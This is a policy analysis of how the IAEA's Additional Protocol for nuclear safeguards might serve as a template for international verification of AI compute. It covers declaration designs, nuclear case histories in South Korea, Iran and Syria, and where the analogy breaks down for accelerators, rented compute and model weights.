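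The government can instead choose managed access, which the protocol allows for national security reasons as well as to protect trade secrets. Staff may, for example, log off computers and switch off devices that display data. This suits a laboratory where civilian and military researchers share a building, because inspectors can still see the civilian work.

The exclusion allows a US declaration to be incomplete. The United States told the IAEA that it would have undeclared nuclear material and activities, including at some locations in its civil programme. An undeclared centrifuge in Germany is therefore evidence of a violation, but one in the United States may show only that officials used the exclusion.

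Russia's exception is wider still, because it also protects the "national interest". A government could cite that interest to withhold something with no military purpose, such as a profitable technology.

### What the reports can establish

A nuclear-weapon state's declarations are most useful when the IAEA can compare them with another state's. Suppose Industralia, one of the IAEA's invented states, has nuclear weapons and a protocol like Russia's, and reports exporting four laser systems for enrichment to Ruritania's Advanced Projects Agency. In the research section of its own declaration, Ruritania describes a study of only two commercial lasers. The IAEA can ask Ruritania about the difference and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, request a visit to the laboratory.

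Uribe and colleagues consider much of the Russian and Chinese information repetitive, because partner countries should report the same dealings. They value the two countries' political support for the system more than the data. They probably undervalue the data, because an importer has to confirm a shipment of listed equipment only when the IAEA asks, so the exporter's report may be the first sign that the equipment exists. For joint research, a second report on the same project lets the IAEA check whether the partner has left anything out.

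However, the comparison helps inspectors check Ruritania but not Industralia. If Ruritania insisted that it had received two lasers, inspectors could search the laboratory in Ruritania but could not examine the shipping records at Industralia's factory. They would also learn nothing if Industralia installed the lasers at home or sold them to another nuclear power that reported only linked activities.

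This is tolerable for nuclear safeguards because Industralia already has nuclear weapons. The American protocol also had diplomatic value, since the State Department believed the American signature had encouraged many other states to accept protocols early.

### Three designs for AI

The nuclear powers were excused because they already had the weapons that safeguards were meant to stop states from acquiring. That reason does not apply to AI. The United States and China have the most compute, and an agreement on advanced AI would mainly concern what they do next. A secret training run in either country would matter more than almost anything a state with a few thousand chips could do.

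Negotiators could give these leaders lighter duties than other states, the same duties, or heavier ones. The table shows how each design would apply to the United States, China, a Gulf state with 800,000 H100-equivalents that belong mostly to American companies, and a small state with 2,000 at universities and a weather service.

| State | Lighter duties for leaders | Equal duties | Heavier duties above a threshold |
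|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip exports to other states, and computing services for them | All large campuses, factories, exports and research | The same, plus monthly inventories, notice of large training runs and regular inspections |
| China | As for the United States | As for the United States | As for the United States |
| Gulf state | Everything on its territory | Everything on its territory | Everything, with the heavier duties if the foreign-owned chips count |
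| Small state | Everything, in a short yearly report | The same short report | The same short report |

The best argument for giving AI leaders lighter duties is that they might sign. In January 1997 the United States warned that any attempt to get the nuclear powers to accept more than the text Britain had presented would fail, and even that text produced usable reports. Under an AI version, a verification body would learn where exported accelerators had gone. If the aim were to stop dangerous capabilities from reaching more countries, that information would be a large part of what the body needed.

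The design would work well in the Gulf state. If an American exporter reported 50,000 accelerators and the Gulf state declared 45,000, inspectors could look for the other 5,000. But an American company could train the same model in Texas without the United States declaring the campus or the run, so companies would have a reason to keep their most sensitive work at home. If the AI agreement copied the nuclear link, it would also leave out sales between the leading AI states. Export reports would omit American accelerators sent to China, which are among the shipments likely to interest other governments most.

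The small state would have to declare its weather computer while the United States left campuses hundreds of times larger undeclared. The small state could fairly make the same complaint about commercial disadvantage that Germany and Japan made in the 1960s.

Under **equal duties**, every state would declare the same things, which would remove that complaint. More importantly, the United States and China could compare each other's declarations field by field, and neither would have to accept an exemption for its rival's largest campuses. A company also couldn't avoid disclosure by moving from Texas to the Gulf, since governments in both places would have to report the same information.

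Under equal rules, American companies would reveal far more than anyone else, because the American declaration might describe hundreds of buildings and a small state's only two. The same rules would also have to suit very different states. Monthly inventories would help inspectors follow the largest campuses, but if all 144 states that had an Additional Protocol at the end of 2025 had to submit them, the verification body would receive 1,728 a year, many listing very few chips. If negotiators chose yearly reports to spare small states, the AI leaders' reports would come too late to be useful.

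**Heavier duties above a threshold.** This design would add duties to the equal ones for the states with the most compute. Its main advantage is that inspectors would spend their time where an omission could do the most damage. It could also be fair to the leaders, because the United States and China would both be above the threshold and the extra duties would bind them both. The small state would have little to do, though exporters' reports would still show if it suddenly imported 100,000 accelerators.

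The threshold might work better as a share of the world's compute than as a fixed number, which would soon be out of date. Epoch AI estimated the world total at 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, so a 5 percent threshold would have been 750,000. China's official capacity in June was about 1.1 million H100-equivalents on the lower conversion, which would have exceeded 5 percent even if the world total had grown by 40 percent since the estimate.

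The Gulf state would be just above the threshold if chips were counted by territory and far below it if they were counted by ownership. Each chip should count towards both totals. If only territory counted, a country could stay below the threshold by putting its companies' chips abroad. Counting only by ownership would leave the Gulf government with no duty to admit regular inspectors, although only it could let them in. The Gulf state could report buildings, power and deliveries, and the United States could report its companies' training runs there.

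The obvious objection to a threshold is that the states above it are the ones most able to refuse. No nuclear power accepted heavier duties than other states, and a threshold would require the AI leaders to do what the five nuclear-weapon states avoided in 1997. They might agree if each wanted to see inside the other's campuses more than it wanted to protect its own. If they refused, equal duties would be a better compromise than the nuclear arrangement, which would miss most of the work that an AI agreement is supposed to cover.

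### What a military exclusion would hide

Any of these designs could fail if it included an exclusion as broad as the American one. A military reactor or weapons plant is usually a distinct building with its own purpose, but an accelerator can analyse satellite photographs for an army and train a commercial model on the same day. A cloud company may also move a customer's work between buildings without telling the customer.

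Suppose Birch, the invented AI developer, rents 2,000 of the 20,000 B300s in hall H-2 at its Lowmarsh campus to Ruritania's army. Ruritania could apply an exclusion in several ways. The last column shows how long the hidden chips would need for the 90-day training run from the earlier examples:

| What Ruritania excludes | B300s missing from the declaration | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|
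| What the army computes | None | – |
| The rented accelerators | 2,000 | 180 days |
| Hall H-2 | 20,000 | 18 days |
| The whole campus | 60,000 | 6 days |

The American wording, which protects locations "associated with" a sensitive activity, could support any of these choices. If the army's work moved around the campus, officials could plausibly justify even the last one. A company that sold a little computing to the military at every campus might then be left out of the declaration entirely. Under the Russian wording, a government could exclude a purely commercial AI developer on the grounds that the developer's success was in the national interest.

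An exclusion of unknown size would also undermine the national balance of accelerators. In the earlier example, inspectors could not account for 8,000 of Ruritania's chips. If Ruritania could say that an unspecified number were in military use, inspectors could conclude nothing from the gap, however large it became.

An AI agreement should therefore count the military's chips but exempt what they are used for. Managed access would let inspectors count the chips without learning about the military's work. Most measures in the American managed-access arrangement would be acceptable, but inspectors would have to insist that power meters stay on, because a blank meter could hide thousands of working accelerators.

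Some governments would still refuse to admit inspectors to a secret military data center. The treaty could let them withhold its location if they declared the number of chips in it, and could cap the national total. The verification body could compare the declared number with production and import records, which would still include chips delivered to the army. The treaty should set the cap itself, because the defence ministry would have a strong interest in a generous one. The American nuclear exclusion, by contrast, leaves each decision to the department concerned.

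Even a small cap could be too high for a strict agreement. Two percent of Ruritania's 478,000 accelerators is about 9,600. If they were H100s, they could finish the 90-day training run in about 94 days, and they would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in about three days. A cap of this size might suit an agreement that only required states to report their compute, but a ban on large training runs would need inspectors, or a trusted device, inside the military data center too.

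## What expanded declarations have revealed and missed

States without nuclear weapons have no national security exclusion, so their record is a better test of the Additional Protocol than the nuclear powers' record. On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had a protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of those 144 states, 138 have comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the other six are the five nuclear-weapon states and India. Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026, which would make the total 146.

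For a state with a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, the IAEA tries to reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. If the state has no protocol, the IAEA can conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful activities. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63. It had also drawn the conclusion for 75 states in 2024.

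A state can lack this conclusion without being under suspicion. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine because the war keeps inspectors away from some declared material, although they found nothing in the country that raised a proliferation concern. The conclusion means that the IAEA found no indication of undeclared material or activities. It does not prove that there are none, because the IAEA could have missed them.

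The IAEA uses what it knows about a state to decide where to concentrate its inspections. Analysts estimate how long the state would need to follow each path to a bomb, including paths through undeclared plants, and give most attention to the paths that are quick or involve sensitive material. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states with the broader conclusion. Almost all of those states could expect as many field visits as before, or fewer.

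### South Korea's first declaration

South Korea's protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004. On 23 August, with its first expanded declaration, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had enriched uranium without reporting it. By November the IAEA knew of four kinds of unreported work, described in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004):

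| Work | Years | Amounts | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium powder; product at 0.72 percent uranium-235, barely above the natural level | An IAEA enquiry based on open sources, answered in October 2004 |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated fuel; less than 40 mg in the solution, by South Korea's estimate | IAEA samples, then an admission in March 2004 |
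| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | Partly the August declaration, partly the inspections that followed |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg enriched to 10 percent on average, with a peak of 77 percent | The August declaration |

Even without the Protocol, South Korea should have reported all of this under its older safeguards agreement, in force since 1975.

The declaration did not expose the plutonium experiment either. In 1981 operators irradiated a small fuel assembly in a research reactor in Seoul for 82 days. Scientists dissolved it in April and May 1982, but the official inventory of 31 May still listed it as being in the reactor core, and in 1983 South Korea wrote it off as unirradiated. These false accounts went undetected until November 1997, when IAEA samples from the reactor's hot cells contained two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The sampling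 technique was still new, so the IAEA treated the result with caution. It raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea did not admit to the experiment. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment the following March, almost five months before its declaration.

The IAEA had already asked to visit the laser centre in Daejeon in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Once the protocol was in force, the government let inspectors in but said they could take samples only after it had submitted its declaration. It still maintained that the laser programme had used no nuclear material. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the research institute told its own ministry about the experiments only in late June 2004.

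The duty to declare probably determined when South Korea's laser work was revealed, and perhaps whether it was revealed at all. The Protocol's research item covers only work without nuclear material, so listing the laser programme there would have repeated in writing the false claim that it used none, shortly before inspectors could take samples. Without the Protocol, South Korea could have kept refusing visits. But the prospect of sampling may have mattered as much as the duty to declare, and the evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

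The first declaration was also incomplete, leaving out the chemical enrichment experiment and some of the uranium metal production. It described three laser enrichment experiments, but the IAEA later counted at least ten related experiments since 1993, some with depleted uranium that the agency had exempted from safeguards. The government said it had not known about any of the work. Sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea* said researchers had tried to block inspections and cover up the evidence.

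On 26 November 2004 the IAEA Board called the failure to report a serious concern. It also noted that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated actively (IAEA, 2004). The Board said the case demonstrated "the utility of the Additional Protocol" and did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* criticises the lack of a settled definition of non-compliance, which left it unclear whether the Board had found South Korea in breach.

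The IAEA closed its investigation in June 2008, according to the Arms Control Association (2008), and drew the broader conclusion for South Korea for 2007. South Korea, which had cooperated, therefore faced criticism but no lasting penalty.

### Iran's two periods under the Protocol

Iran signed an Additional Protocol but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The first period began after an exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The second period was part of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers.

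During the first period, the IAEA reported that Iran had signed a contract in 1998 to buy laser enrichment equipment from a Russian supplier for an undeclared laboratory. IAEA experts thought the system could have made highly enriched uranium if the supplier had delivered all of it. Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, uses this case in *IAEA Safeguards* to argue that exporters and importers should both report such equipment. In September 2005, after two and a half years of intensive inspections, the IAEA said it still could not clarify some important issues. Iran stopped applying the protocol in early 2006, after the Board voted to report it to the Security Council.

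In the second period, inspectors used complementary access to visit three undeclared locations, at Turquzabad in 2019 and at Varamin and "Marivan" in 2020, according to the IAEA (2024). Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that they had found man-made uranium particles at all three (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). The IAEA concluded that the three locations had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s.

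These visits were valuable, but they came almost two decades after the work had ended. The IAEA asked for access to the second and third locations in January 2020. Iran did not agree until 26 August, according to Crisis Group, although the Protocol normally requires 24 hours' notice.

When Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, it stopped sending expanded declarations, including those on workshops that make centrifuge parts. The IAEA could no longer work out how many centrifuges Iran might have outside its declared plants, and it lost complementary access to other locations. Regular inspections of the declared plants continued under Iran's older safeguards agreement, which is how the IAEA knows that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent in June 2025, enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

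That month Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. They cancelled the visit, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors would probably have known about the plant much earlier if Iran had not refused to follow the 1992 rule on early design information.

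The IAEA (2025) said that Iran had sent no material accounting reports since the strikes began and had passed a law on 2 July 2025 suspending cooperation. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that inspectors had visited each undamaged facility at least once by February 2026. Renewed fighting that month halted all inspections. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they resumed in June, but only at the Bushehr power station, and that inspectors visited no other facility in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

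The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but by that meeting the agency had not checked Iran's for about 17 months. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. The European Union replies that Iran has no right to suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Restoring the Protocol would not by itself settle this dispute, because inspectors first need access to the places where Iran kept its declared uranium.

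### Syria and other states without a protocol

Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol when Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007. In April 2008, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nearly finished reactor. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained man-made uranium particles. Syria then refused further visits to the site and to three other possibly related locations. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its Board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

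A protocol might have helped inspectors return to Syria after 2008, but it probably would not have helped them find the reactor before the bombing. They would have needed a reason to choose an unremarkable building in the desert, and the governments that had suspicions did not share them. Export reports would not have helped much either, since the United States said the reactor was built with help from North Korea, which has no protocol requiring it to report exports. IAEA efforts to investigate Syria continued long afterwards, and UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) mentions renewed inspections there.

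Forty-seven states had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in mid-2025. A government can refuse a protocol without having a secret weapons programme. Egypt has long objected to taking on new duties while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and naval reactor programme, and it already has a joint inspection agency with Argentina. For governments with very small nuclear programmes, the extra administration may seem pointless.

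### Powers for states that do not cooperate

Goldschmidt argued in 2008 that when a state has broken its safeguards agreement and does not cooperate fully, the IAEA needs more authority than the Protocol provides. For example, the Protocol does not give inspectors a general right to interview scientists or read procurement records. In its reports, the IAEA called for such access in Iran, but the Board's requests were not binding without the Security Council's support.

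Under Goldschmidt's proposal, the Council would agree in advance on what to do in any such case. If the Board found a state in non-compliance and the IAEA asked for help, the Council would require the state to accept a temporary protocol. It would have to:

- describe its nuclear research and equipment imports since it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- identify the people and organisations that did the research
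- report listed equipment that it had made itself, and what became of equipment from closed plants
- give inspectors prompt access to people, documents and additional locations

If the state still refused, the Council would order it to suspend enrichment and similar work, and then require other countries to end military cooperation with it. Goldschmidt thinks that under these rules the Board would have reported Iran in November 2003 instead of February 2006. In 2003 Iran had no operating centrifuge plant at Natanz and seemed ready to negotiate.

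The proposal would not work "automatically", because each case would still need a new Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto despite an earlier promise. Even a binding demand may not produce access. In September 2026 Iran was still ignoring resolutions that called on it to ratify and apply its protocol, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The proposal would still have shortened arguments about what inspectors may ask for, since the list would already exist.

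### What the record can prove

States choose whether to accept an Additional Protocol, so a low number of violations among those that accept one does not show that it prevents violations. A government planning a secret programme has good reason to refuse, and most states that accept may never have wanted a bomb. A fair comparison would need similar states with and without a protocol, but there are too few serious cases to make one.

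Undetected programmes also make the detection rate hard to estimate. If inspectors expose one secret project in 20 years, there may have been one project and perfect detection, or ten projects and a 10 percent chance of finding each. The published record would look the same in both cases. The IAEA's list of 75 states with no indication of undeclared activity is not enough to determine which is true.

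In several of the best-known cases, the first lead came from outside the declaration system. Exiles revealed Natanz, and American officials identified the Syrian building after Israel had destroyed it. Israel's prime minister publicly named Turquzabad in September 2018, months before inspectors went there. South Korea's plutonium experiment is the main exception. The IAEA discovered it through its own samples, but inspectors took the first of those samples more than six years before the protocol entered into force.

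In Iran, the Protocol was more useful for testing leads than for producing them. Few governments that distrusted Israel would have believed an Israeli accusation, but uranium particles collected by international inspectors were much harder to dismiss. In South Korea, the Protocol also helped reveal information that the IAEA did not have. These two cases are good evidence that wider declarations and access can work, but they cannot show how often such measures succeed.

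Some supporters also see joining the Protocol as the strongest sign a state can give that its nuclear intentions are peaceful, because a state with something to hide would want to avoid the extra scrutiny. This is plausible for a country with a large nuclear industry, such as South Korea. The signal is weaker for a state that has almost nothing to declare, or one that can stop applying the Protocol at any time, as Iran did. Brazil's refusal to join is also a poor guide to its intentions, because there are other explanations for it.

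### Lessons for AI declarations

AI developers should have to keep records from the day a state signs the agreement, before the first declaration is due, because a company could delete the logs of a training run in minutes. The IAEA could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea's laboratories had made because the country dismantled them in 1994, and officials said that no operating records survived from the plutonium experiment.

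The first declaration should also let governments report past work they had not disclosed. South Korea escaped sanctions by admitting its experiments and cooperating, and a government that finds an old, unreported training run should expect similar treatment. The grace period for these reports should cover only work done before the agreement took effect, or it would encourage new violations. Inspectors should visit soon after the grace period ends, so that officials expect someone to check their answers.

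An AI agreement should not depend on states choosing to apply it provisionally. Negotiators could require states to ratify it and to give a year's notice before withdrawing, with inspections continuing until the year was over. Iran's case suggests that a determined government would shut inspectors out anyway, but a notice rule would at least make this a clear breach. Computing capacity grows so fast that, after a gap as long as Iran's, an old inventory would be of little use in judging what a state could train.

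The verification body should be able to accept intelligence from governments, as the IAEA does, but it would need its own evidence, such as power records or satellite images, to confirm a tip.

Even good evidence may not prevent a conflict. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* supports an international AI inspectorate but notes that countries attacked Iran even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. The remaining disagreement was about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder for inspectors to verify than activity at an enrichment plant. Governments could similarly agree on how many AI accelerators a rival has and still fear how it plans to use them.

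A government that fears an attack may also see a declaration as a list of targets. Iran has complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that the agency keep its own information confidential. An AI verification body would need equally strict confidentiality rules for site maps and cable routes. Secrecy could do a lot to protect smaller campuses, but would do little for the largest ones, which satellites can already find.

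## Where the template fails for AI

The Additional Protocol was an addition to an existing system, and it works only because four things are true of nuclear weapons programmes:

- A programme needs a scarce physical input, so the input marks the activity.
- The IAEA already has a trusted account of that input.
- Related activities, such as making centrifuges and running an enrichment plant, leave traces that inspectors can compare.
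- Governments have agreed on what is forbidden, so an inconsistency may be evidence of something worse than careless paperwork.

When all four conditions hold, a state that must also describe its research, buildings and exports will find it harder to hide a bomb programme. The argument for copying the Protocol assumes that AI meets the same conditions, but AI meets each one only in part or not at all.

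### Accelerators as the scarce input

Many countries mine uranium, but AI accelerators depend on a few suppliers, which makes them easier to control in this respect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

But owning accelerators reveals much less about the owner's intentions. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. Some power stations do use recycled plutonium, so the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) goes too far in describing these two processes as having no peaceful purpose. Still, inspectors who find either process in an undeclared building have found something close to a weapon. AI has no comparable step. The same accelerators can train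 a medical model or one that plans cyberattacks, and their operator can switch between the two in minutes.

A developer also needs most of the chips only for training. Every bomb requires its own plutonium or enriched uranium, but a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators can run on a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

### No inventory to start from

By 1997, states had kept accounts of their nuclear material under comprehensive safeguards agreements for about 25 years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes these accounts as the centre of the IAEA's system and the Protocol's measures as an expansion of it. The Protocol could allow approximate figures because it built on these existing accounts.

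Nobody has such accounts for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimates that there were about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Its satellite inventory has since grown to cover 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. A secret data center with 1 percent of those 3.4 million would have 34,000 chips, more than three times the number of H100s in the 90-day training run from the earlier examples.

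A state's first AI declaration would therefore become the baseline for all later ones. If Ruritania left 34,000 accelerators out of its opening stock and hid them from inspectors, every later yearly balance would still add up. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" without a counterpart to the agency's physical verification would copy the institution without the source of its knowledge.

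The history Baker reviews is more encouraging, because nuclear safeguards also began as a partial system. They covered only research reactors at first and expanded to other facilities during the 1960s. A register of accelerators could similarly begin with new chips as they leave the few factories that make them. Older, unregistered chips would become a smaller share of the world total each year, but the danger they pose would fall more slowly, because better algorithms would let the same chips train more capable models.

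### No agreed violation

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that AI proposals often mix. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Under arms control treaties, rival states check each other's compliance with limits they have both accepted, such as limits on missile numbers. In both cases, inspectors know what would count as a violation.

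AI inspectors would not know what counts as a violation, because no limit has been agreed. An agreement to slow frontier AI was still only a proposal in September 2026, when the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* urged Australia to develop ways of verifying one. The drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare propose limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the same training run could be a grave breach of one draft and lawful under another. Without any limit, the 8,000 accelerators missing from Ruritania's yearly balance would show only that someone had kept poor records.

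States could agree on something weaker than a ban. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Both could continue to develop AI, but starting a large run without notice would violate the agreement. Inconsistencies in a country's declarations would then be evidence of a possible violation, even if the two governments disagreed about which capabilities are too dangerous. But the agreement would appeal only to countries that expect any lead to be temporary because, as Daley acknowledges, a government that expected a decisive and lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to warn its rival.

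### Host, owner and user

In a nuclear laboratory, the equipment, the material and the people who use them are usually in one place. Rented accelerators can involve three countries. Suppose a company in Industralia owns 10,000 H100s in Uratopia and rents them to Cedar, the AI developer based in Ruritania:

| Party | Country | What it can report | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host government | Uratopia | The building, its power supply and the number of chips | Who is using the chips |
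| Owner | Industralia | The customer's name and the hours rented | What the customer is computing |
| User | Ruritania | The model, the code and their purpose | Which building the chips are in |

Uratopia could truthfully declare a hall with 10,000 accelerators "for commercial rental", and inspectors could confirm every detail without learning that Cedar existed.

Cedar could also save a partly trained model and continue training it somewhere else. If Cedar trained the model for 30 days in each of three countries, each host would see a run of about 10^25 FLOP. An agreement that required notice above 2 × 10^25 FLOP would cover none of these runs, although they total 3 × 10^25. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution rather than detection, since every chip involved might be on a register.

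Remote use can make AI chips easier for inspectors to find. Barnett recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent instead, so that the chips stay in a small number of large data centers. However, the chips' users would be harder to identify.

### Copying a finished model

A model's weights are the parameters that training produces. Barnett gives their size as about one terabyte for the leading open models, so copying them over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory will not reveal the theft as it would reveal a missing kilogram of plutonium.

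A developer also cannot easily prove that it has deleted a model, because during training it spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, even for a developer that has destroyed every copy.

A copied model can also be developed further with little additional compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can give a model more computing time for each answer, or use it to train a smaller one. They can also fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. 100 H100s could fine-tune the model from the 90-day run within 90 days.

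Inspectors therefore need to learn of a forbidden run before it ends. Daley writes that if they detect it only after the developer has copied the model, they have "information, not a warning".

### How quickly a fixed threshold wears out

Better algorithms and training data steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

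Suppose a capability that worries governments takes 10^26 FLOP today, and they require a declaration for any training run above 10^25, which leaves a tenfold margin. The time until a developer can reach the capability without declaring anything is:

years = log(10^26 ÷ 10^25) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

At tenfold a year, the answer is one year. The hardware for a 90-day run also shrinks, from about 32,000 H100s today to 3,200 after one year, 320 after two and 32 after three. The result depends heavily on the rate:

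| Yearly reduction in compute | Tenfold margin used up | 10,000 H100s are enough | 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 11 years |
| 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 4 months | 1.9 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably detect data centers with about 10,000 or more H100s. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues set their limits low partly as a buffer against better algorithms.

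The 2.7-fold rate comes from an older estimate, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that the compute needed for pretraining halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the models that reached each capability level with the least compute.

All these estimates are based on little data, and the last column of the table is the most doubtful. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes that help more at larger scale account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains the paper extrapolates. One was the switch from an older design to the Transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times larger. A group with 16 chips might therefore gain much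 less than a large company. Progress might also slow if an agreement stopped the largest runs from growing. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, governments would have to revise the threshold within about three years, and the Protocol's equipment lists have not changed since 1997.

Compute can be a poor guide to capability even without a long delay. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

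### Yearly reports in 2026

Under the Protocol's calendar, a list of models complete at the end of 2025 would reach the verification body by 15 May 2026 and could remain the latest one until 15 May 2027. It would not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI ranked first on its capabilities index on 16 September 2026, or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked lower. It would also omit two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, for which Epoch AI published tests two months later.

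A list of hardware would go out of date in the same way. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, and reports that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If its hardware grew at that rate, by May 2027 the company would have almost seven times as much as the list showed.

### The critics' case

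*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) rejects the nuclear analogy altogether. It describes the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Accelerators meet that condition only partly and for a limited time. Smugglers already take advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up, and anyone can copy a trained model.

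Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI is useful in almost every industry and that its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. They would rather build on standard-setting bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They warn that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical solutions.

The cartel argument is a strong objection to keeping AI from other countries but a weaker one to declarations, because reporting a shipment does not stop it. China's growing chip industry would make export reports less useful mainly if China stayed outside the agreement. The point about gradual value may even support declarations. If a country's advantage simply grows with its compute, 10,000 hidden chips among millions matter little, and rough counts are good enough. Small omissions matter more if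 some level of AI would give its owner a lasting lead. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might do so but call it an unproven concept. Standards bodies could make AI products safer, but they would not tell the United States and China how much compute the other has.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's group at Uppsala University studied 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Their paper, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), supports inspections but describes three obstacles. The first is dual use. A chemical weapons inspector can test for sarin, but an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The second is staffing, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The third is the pace of change. The inspection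 rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

### Replies on cost, visibility and speed

Closing the pay gap would be expensive but affordable. Inspectors would not need to be leading AI engineers to count chips and read power meters, although they might to examine training code. Paying 100 leading engineers $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. That is about what the organisation that monitors nuclear tests budgeted for verification in 2020, and about 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter. It would be harder to stop these engineers from leaving for the companies they had inspected.

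Baker's comparison suggests that inspections would also be manageable. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, when there were between 100 and 1,000 large data centers of all kinds. Baker estimates that interruptions to nuclear plants cost 0.002 percent of the world's economic output. Interruptions to data centers would cost at most about 0.006 percent by his estimate, even if AI chips produced all of the world's output.

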